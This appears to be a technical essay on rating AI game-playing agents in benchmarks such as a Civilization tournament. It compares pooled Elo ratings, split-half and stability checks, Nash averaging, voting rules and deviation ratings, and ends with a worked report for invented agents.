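pooled rating = overall rating + w × (cell rating − overall rating)

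w = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error of the cell)

Kimi's Briefed configuration has an overall rating of 1503 and a domination rating of 1612, with a standard error of about 55. The formula also uses the true variance between strategies, which nobody has published for this benchmark. If the standard deviation between strategies is 50 points, w = 2,500/(2,500 + 3,025) = 0.45, and the pooled rating is 1503 + 0.45 × 109, or about 1552. If the same domination rating came from 100 games, the standard error would be 23, w would be 0.83 and the pooled rating would be about 1593.

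Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, compares 27 language models on its HUMAINE leaderboard. It pools the ratings with a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model, the standard method for ratings of this kind, and takes people's demographic groups into account. The 21,352 judgements average only about 61 for each pair of models, even before they are divided by group.

Pooling makes ratings more accurate on average, but it lowers the ratings of true specialists too much when they have few games. The value that pooling pulls ratings towards also matters. If every agent has a high rating when it pursues domination, each agent's domination rating should be pulled towards its overall rating plus the average advantage of domination.

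### Split halves, repeat runs and the stability test

A simple way to check a pattern is to split the games randomly into two halves and look for it in both. For example, an evaluator might check whether an agent's best strategy is the same in each half. With four equally good strategies and equal numbers of games, the halves would agree by chance a quarter of the time, so it's best to repeat the split many times and for many agents.

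Across Zhang and colleagues' ten board games, the rank correlation between halves of the data averaged 0.47. For Splendor, most splits gave correlations between −0.07 and 0.44. These figures understate the reliability of the full data because each half contains only half the matches. For ordinary correlations, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the full reliability as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves, so a correlation of 0.5 implies a full reliability of about 0.67.

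Both halves share any bug or peculiarity of the original experiment, so new runs are a stronger check. Shadarevian and colleagues reran games after correcting errors in their rulebooks and software, and no model moved more than one place. Repeats can also show that an effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Qwen Code's advantage in Splendor was 58.3 points in the matched experiment but 20.8 in the main tournament, which had different opponents. Entering the same configuration twice under different names is another check, because any gap between the two copies must be due to luck or the schedule.

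Chen and colleagues tested how quickly their overall ratings settle. For each configuration, they first fitted ratings to all the games without it. They then added its games one at a time, in the order they were played, and refitted the ratings after each.

In the Simple configuration, Sonnet's rating settled near 1503 within 20 games. Kimi's was unstable for about 40 games and settled near 1436 after 50 to 60. Qwen-3.5 did well in its first few games, and its early rating was about 1550, but it fell to about 1450 after 20 games and about 1425 after 50 to 60. Stopping early would have placed Qwen above the built-in AI instead of well below it.

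Chen and colleagues conclude that they have enough games to separate broad tiers of agents. That seems fair for configurations with 100 games or more, but a rating that levels off as games are added can be misleading. Sonnet played only 28 games, so its rating after 20 already used most of the data behind its final rating, and the two could hardly have differed much. The order of the games also matters, because a rating may shift when the opponents change. Adding the games in many random orders would reduce this problem.

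The test also covers only overall ratings. The highlighted per-strategy ratings are based on 15 diplomacy games and 17 domination games, fewer than any configuration needed for its overall rating to settle.

### An order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and an evaluator can stop as soon as the data fail one:

1. Choose the split and a minimum number of games per cell before looking at the ratings. In eight-player games, about 40 is a sensible minimum for finding a 100-point difference from the baseline.
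2. Calculate uncertainty ranges by resampling whole games.
3. Compare the spread of the cells with the spread expected from luck. If it is no larger, publish the overall ratings and leave out the split.
4. Correct the p-values for every cell tested.
5. Pool the remaining ratings, and show the original ratings and numbers of games beside them.
6. Look for the main differences in random halves of the data, then run new games for the one or two that would change a decision.

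A split may have gone too far if the highest and lowest ratings all belong to the smallest cells, if leaving out one game changes an agent's best strategy, or if redrawn sets of games often leave a cell empty. A cell with one game is empty in about 37% of redrawn sets, and a cell with three games is empty in about 5%. Sonnet's Simple configuration mainly pursued something other than science in three games.

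More games won't remove a selection effect, because they only make the misleading number more precise.

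## Choosing what to publish beside or instead of one ranking

Elo ratings change when near-copies of an agent join the field, and they can't represent a cycle, so researchers have designed other ways to rank agents from their results. An evaluator could publish one of these rankings instead of Elo, or keep a simple ranking and publish a breakdown beside it.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' alternative, Nash averaging, replaces the plain average over opponents with a weighted one. The weights come from an imaginary game played on the table of results:

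1. Two contestants each pick an agent without seeing the other's pick. They may pick at random, with any probabilities they like.
2. Each contestant scores the log-odds that its agent beats the other's.
3. The evaluator looks for an equilibrium, a set of probabilities from which neither contestant would gain by departing. If there are several, the evaluator takes the one that spreads the picks most evenly.
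4. An agent's rating is its average log-odds of beating an opponent drawn with those probabilities.

In the cycle where P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each 70% of the time, every agent gets a third of the weight and a rating of zero. If the organisers enter ten copies of R, the copies share R's third and all the ratings stay at zero. With the same ten copies, Q's Elo rating was 218 points above P's.

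The method also works for a collection of tasks, with one contestant picking an agent and the other picking a task that the agent is bad at. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 players on 54 Atari video games, and the one human baseline tied for first place with the best AI agents. The researchers concluded that AI agents had seemed better than people on average because the collection had too many games that suited the agents.

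However, the equilibrium may use very little of the data. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) tried Nash averaging on eight agents and 54 Atari games, and only four games received any weight. When they added human scores and a player that moves at random, four games again received all the weight, but only *Breakout* had been among the first four.

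Small changes in the results can also cause large changes in the ratings. Suppose P beats Q 82% of the time, Q beats R 82% of the time, and P and R are almost even. If R wins 51% of its games against P, the three agents form a cycle and tie. If P wins 51% instead, P beats everyone and gets all the weight, so the other agents' ratings depend only on their games against P. Q falls to the equivalent of 263 Elo points below P, although Q's own results haven't changed.

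Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to care about a task that the equilibrium gives no weight.

### Treating each task as a voter

Lanctot and colleagues instead propose treating each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. The tasks can use different scoring scales, because only the order of the agents within each task matters.

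Their example is a pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Three agents finish in these orders:

| First | Second | Third | Events with this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 2 |
| B | C | A | 1 |
| A | C | B | 1 |
| A | B | C | 1 |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three. A finishes ahead of C in the other two and ahead of B in four, so A and C each win six of their ten comparisons. Elo gives them the same rating, even though C beats each of the others in most events.

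Copeland's method counts how many opponents each agent beats in a majority of events. It ranks C first with two, A second with one and B last with none. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, and A and C tie again with six points each. The choice of rule therefore decides whether C wins outright, and it depends on which properties the evaluator wants:

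| Rule | Ranks first any agent that beats every other | Unaffected by near-copies of an agent | If two groups of tasks agree on a winner, keeps it when they merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that always returns a definite result can have both the first and the third property. Maximal lotteries, the rule that Lanctot and colleagues favour, avoids the conflict by returning probabilities. It uses the same kind of imaginary game as Nash averaging, but scores the contestants by the margin of votes between their agents. In the pentathlon, it gives C a probability of 100%. In a cycle, several agents would share the probability.

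There is some evidence that certain voting methods can predict results better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues took 31,049 games of Diplomacy between people, a seven-player board game about alliances, and treated each game as a vote. They built rankings from most of the games and used them to predict the finishing orders in the other 3,000. One voting method, Copeland's, made fewer errors than Elo, but another, the Borda count, made more.

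A voting rule ignores the size of each win, so a narrow lead counts as much as a large one. It also counts repeated tasks as extra votes. If the pentathlon's organisers add two more events that rank the agents A, B, C, A beats C by four events to three and takes first place. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because a method that ignored repeated tasks would leave users no way to give important tasks more weight.

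### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works for two players with opposed interests. With more players, or with interests that partly coincide, a game can have many equilibria that would produce different ratings. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, found a way to keep the indifference to copies without having to choose between them:

1. Imagine a mediator who draws one option for every player from a joint set of probabilities. In a benchmark, the options are agents or tasks.
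2. For each option, calculate how much a player would gain on average by always choosing it while the others follow the draw.
3. Find the probabilities that make the largest of these gains as small as possible. The options that reach this largest gain receive it as their rating.
4. Hold those ratings fixed and repeat the step for the remaining options until every option has a rating.

The ratings are zero or negative because at an equilibrium nobody gains by departing from the draw. Several sets of probabilities may satisfy the procedure, but they all give the same ratings.

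One of the paper's examples is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they make the same move. Rock takes 4 points from scissors, paper takes 2 from rock, and scissors takes 1 from paper. Averaged over the opponent's three possible moves, rock scores −2, paper −2.3 and scissors −3.7. Rock therefore ranks first by average score, even though an opponent who expects rock will choose paper. Deviation ratings give all three moves the same rating, and the ratings stay equal if the evaluator adds any number of players who favour paper.

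Marris and colleagues also rated language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 kinds of task. They treated the evaluation as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task, and the third is rewarded for tasks that separate the models. Four models from 2024 tied for first place: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Each was good at something different. Claude, for example, was good at generating code, and Gemini at summarising. Marris and colleagues showed this by dividing each model's rating into contributions from the separate tasks. Readers who saw only the tie would not know which model to use for which task.

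Deviation rating needs a result for every combination of options, which is unrealistic for large games. Even ignoring seat order, fourteen agents can fill the eight seats of a Civilization game in 203,490 ways if an agent may fill more than one seat, and the Civilization V benchmark has only 307 games. A deviation rating is also harder to interpret than an Elo rating, because the difference between two ratings doesn't predict how often one agent beats the other.

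### What happens when developers aim for a higher rating

The choice of ranking also matters because developers try to make their models rank higher. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated this process in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Each simulated model has a level in each of several skills, and each prompt tests some mixture of them. In every round, a developer adds a new model designed to get the highest rating. The prompts stay the same in half of the experiment, while in the other half each round also adds whichever of 64 candidate prompts best separates the models.

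Over 32 trials, developers who aimed for a high Elo rating produced steadily more specialised models. The models improved mainly at the skills that the first prompts happened to test most, and choosing new prompts by how well they separated the models made this worse. When developers aimed for an equilibrium-based rating instead, the models kept a broader range of skills.

Elo rewards improvement on the average prompt. Suppose writing accounts for 40% of what the prompts test, and coding and maths for 30% each. One unit of improvement in writing raises a model's average score by 0.4, while the same improvement in coding or maths raises it by 0.3. A developer who cares only about the rating will therefore work on writing.

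The simulation shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how strongly real developers respond to it. Developers also care about customers and other benchmarks, and improving one skill often improves others. In a smaller simulation, Marris and colleagues repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter of a group of randomly generated players. In a game with opposed interests, plain averages and deviation ratings both guided the group towards an equilibrium. Deviation ratings had an advantage only in a game with partly shared interests.

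Liu and colleagues also tested how easily someone could push a real model down the ranking. They used 17 language models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 extra prompts its Elo rank had fallen sharply, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ranking even after 500. The same Gemini model judged all the answers, so its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model, but the difference between the two methods doesn't depend on that placing. Anyone can submit similar prompts many times on a public platform, so they consider voting rules inadequate there.

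For Civilization, this suggests that developers who aim only for a high overall rating may all train their agents for whichever victory type succeeds most often against the benchmark's opponents. Publishing a rating for each victory type would give them a reason to work on the other types.

### Equal weights and a skill profile

Google's Game Arena takes the simpler approach of weighting its ten games equally and publishing a skill profile beside the ranking. Equal weighting is also a choice, and Plomecka and colleagues concede that it doesn't account for overlap between games. Five of the ten are two-player board games in which both players see everything.

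The order doesn't depend much on how the results are combined. Plomecka and colleagues combined the same results in six other ways, including by average rank and with equal weight for each category of game. Each alternative reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and none moved a model more than five places out of 39. For a collection like this, an evaluator probably gains more by publishing the separate results than by searching for a better formula.

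The ratings are less stable than the order. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points between two releases of the ranking, after an update to its harness. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about 4 points apart in the first release and 26 apart in the second, although neither had changed. Between the releases, the number of ranked models had grown from 23 to 39, and Claude Opus 5 was no longer active in one of the ten games. The match schedule also affects the ratings. Game Arena saves money by playing fewer matches between models whose order is already clear. In a simulation that concentrated even more on close matches, the top three models' ratings ended 61 to 71 points lower. These models' strength varies between games, so no single rating fits all their results.

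The skill profile also needs checking against the results for each game. Opus scores higher than Sol at planning, and it won 54 of their 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action. But Sol won all eight of their chess games, and the experts who rated the games' demands gave chess the highest score for planning. Plomecka and colleagues also describe differences in how the two models play that no rating or skill score includes. In poker, Opus bet or raised in 49.6% of its actions and Sol in 29.4%.

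### A better formula still needs a breakdown

All these methods change how an evaluator combines results, but none of them identifies the strategy an agent used. Suppose two agents are evenly matched with each other and do equally well against every opponent, but one always plays for science and the other for conquest. Elo, Nash averaging, the voting rules and deviation ratings would all rate them equally. Nash averaging would treat them as copies and split one agent's weight between them.

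Any of the methods can rate each combination of agent and strategy as a separate competitor, but someone must first record the agents' targets and label the games. The methods therefore complement a breakdown by strategy but can't replace it.

A single ranking is still worth keeping. It is easy to read, and rankings averaged over several games predict results in new games fairly well. It also gives developers fewer chances to pick a flattering result. Suppose an agent is equally good at four strategies and plays 15 eight-player games with each. By luck alone, the highest of its four ratings will be about 60 points too high on average. If developers all advertise their agents' best-rated strategies, every agent will look like a specialist.

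The remedy is to choose the splits before the games begin and publish all of them, with the number of games in each. Readers can then see that a high rating came from 15 games and was the highest of four, and can correct for the number of comparisons. Organisers who publish only one ranking still choose which games, opponents and weights to use, and those choices are harder to see when the results appear as a single number.

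### A model report for one agent

Osprey, Kestrel and Heron are invented agents for an eight-player game with four of Civilization's victory types. The built-in AI's level is 1500. All ranges are 95% ranges that count whole games.

**Overall rating:** 1514 (1485 to 1543), with 32 wins in 240 games. An average player would win 30.

**Results by strategy.** The first rating comes from games in which Osprey chose its own target, grouped by the target it held longest. For the second, the organisers assigned Osprey each target for 120 extra games.

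| Strategy | Games | Wins | Rating, own choice | Rating, assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 130 | 15 | 1490 (1451 to 1529) | 1488 (1447 to 1529) |
| Diplomacy | 60 | 12 | 1600 (1543 to 1657) | 1572 (1531 to 1613) |
| Domination | 44 | 5 | 1480 (1413 to 1547) | 1476 (1435 to 1517) |
| Culture | 6 | 0 | Too few games | Not tested |

**Behavioural profile**

| Measure | Osprey |
|---|---|
| Share of game time spent on science, diplomacy, domination and culture | 50%, 24%, 20%, 6% |
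| Share spent on science with a reworded prompt | 44% |
| Pivots per 100 turns | 1.1 |
| Average chance of winning when it pivots, compared with all turns | 9%, compared with 13% |
| 20-turn periods with at least one check on rivals' progress towards victory | 62% |

Each row of the head-to-head results shows how often the first player finished ahead of the second. The last column shows how often their overall ratings predict it would.

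| Pair | Comparisons | First player ahead | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey and the built-in AI | 1,560 | 53% | 52% |
| Osprey and Kestrel | 60 | 42% | 43% |
| Osprey and Heron | 60 | 40% | 55% |
| Kestrel and Heron | 60 | 62% | 62% |

**Setup**

- The exact model version, harness version, prompts, tools, memory and spending limit, with the dates of the games.
- The rules, map settings and turn limit, and how the organisers assigned civilizations.
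- The line-ups: Kestrel joined 60 games and Heron another 60, and the built-in AI filled all the other seats.
- The method of ordering the losers, and its accuracy for each victory type.
- The number of games that ended early because of a crash or an invalid move.
- The plan for splitting the results, with a date before the first game.

The table by strategy shows that Osprey spends half its time on science but does better with diplomacy. The assigned games make it unlikely that Osprey's success with diplomacy comes only from choosing it in favourable positions. In the head-to-head table, Kestrel usually finishes ahead of both other agents and Heron usually finishes ahead of Osprey, so there is no cycle. But Osprey does worse against Heron than the ratings predict. If Heron's report shows that Heron also favours diplomacy, the two may be competing for the same city-states.

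Suppose Kestrel's report lists an overall rating of 1565 (1536 to 1594) and a rating of 1498 (1457 to 1539) in games where its assigned target is diplomacy. Someone entering an agent in a tournament with the same rules and similar opponents, where agents choose their own targets, should pick Kestrel, which is 51 points ahead of Osprey overall. If entrants can add an instruction, the choice is much closer, because Osprey's rating is 1572 when it has to pursue diplomacy.

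A game studio that wants a computer opponent for a scenario players can win only through diplomacy should compare the assigned diplomacy ratings, where Osprey leads by 74 points. But every player in that scenario will want the same city-states, and Osprey's results against Heron suggest that it may play poorly when others compete for them. The studio should therefore run a few dozen games of the scenario with each agent before it decides.
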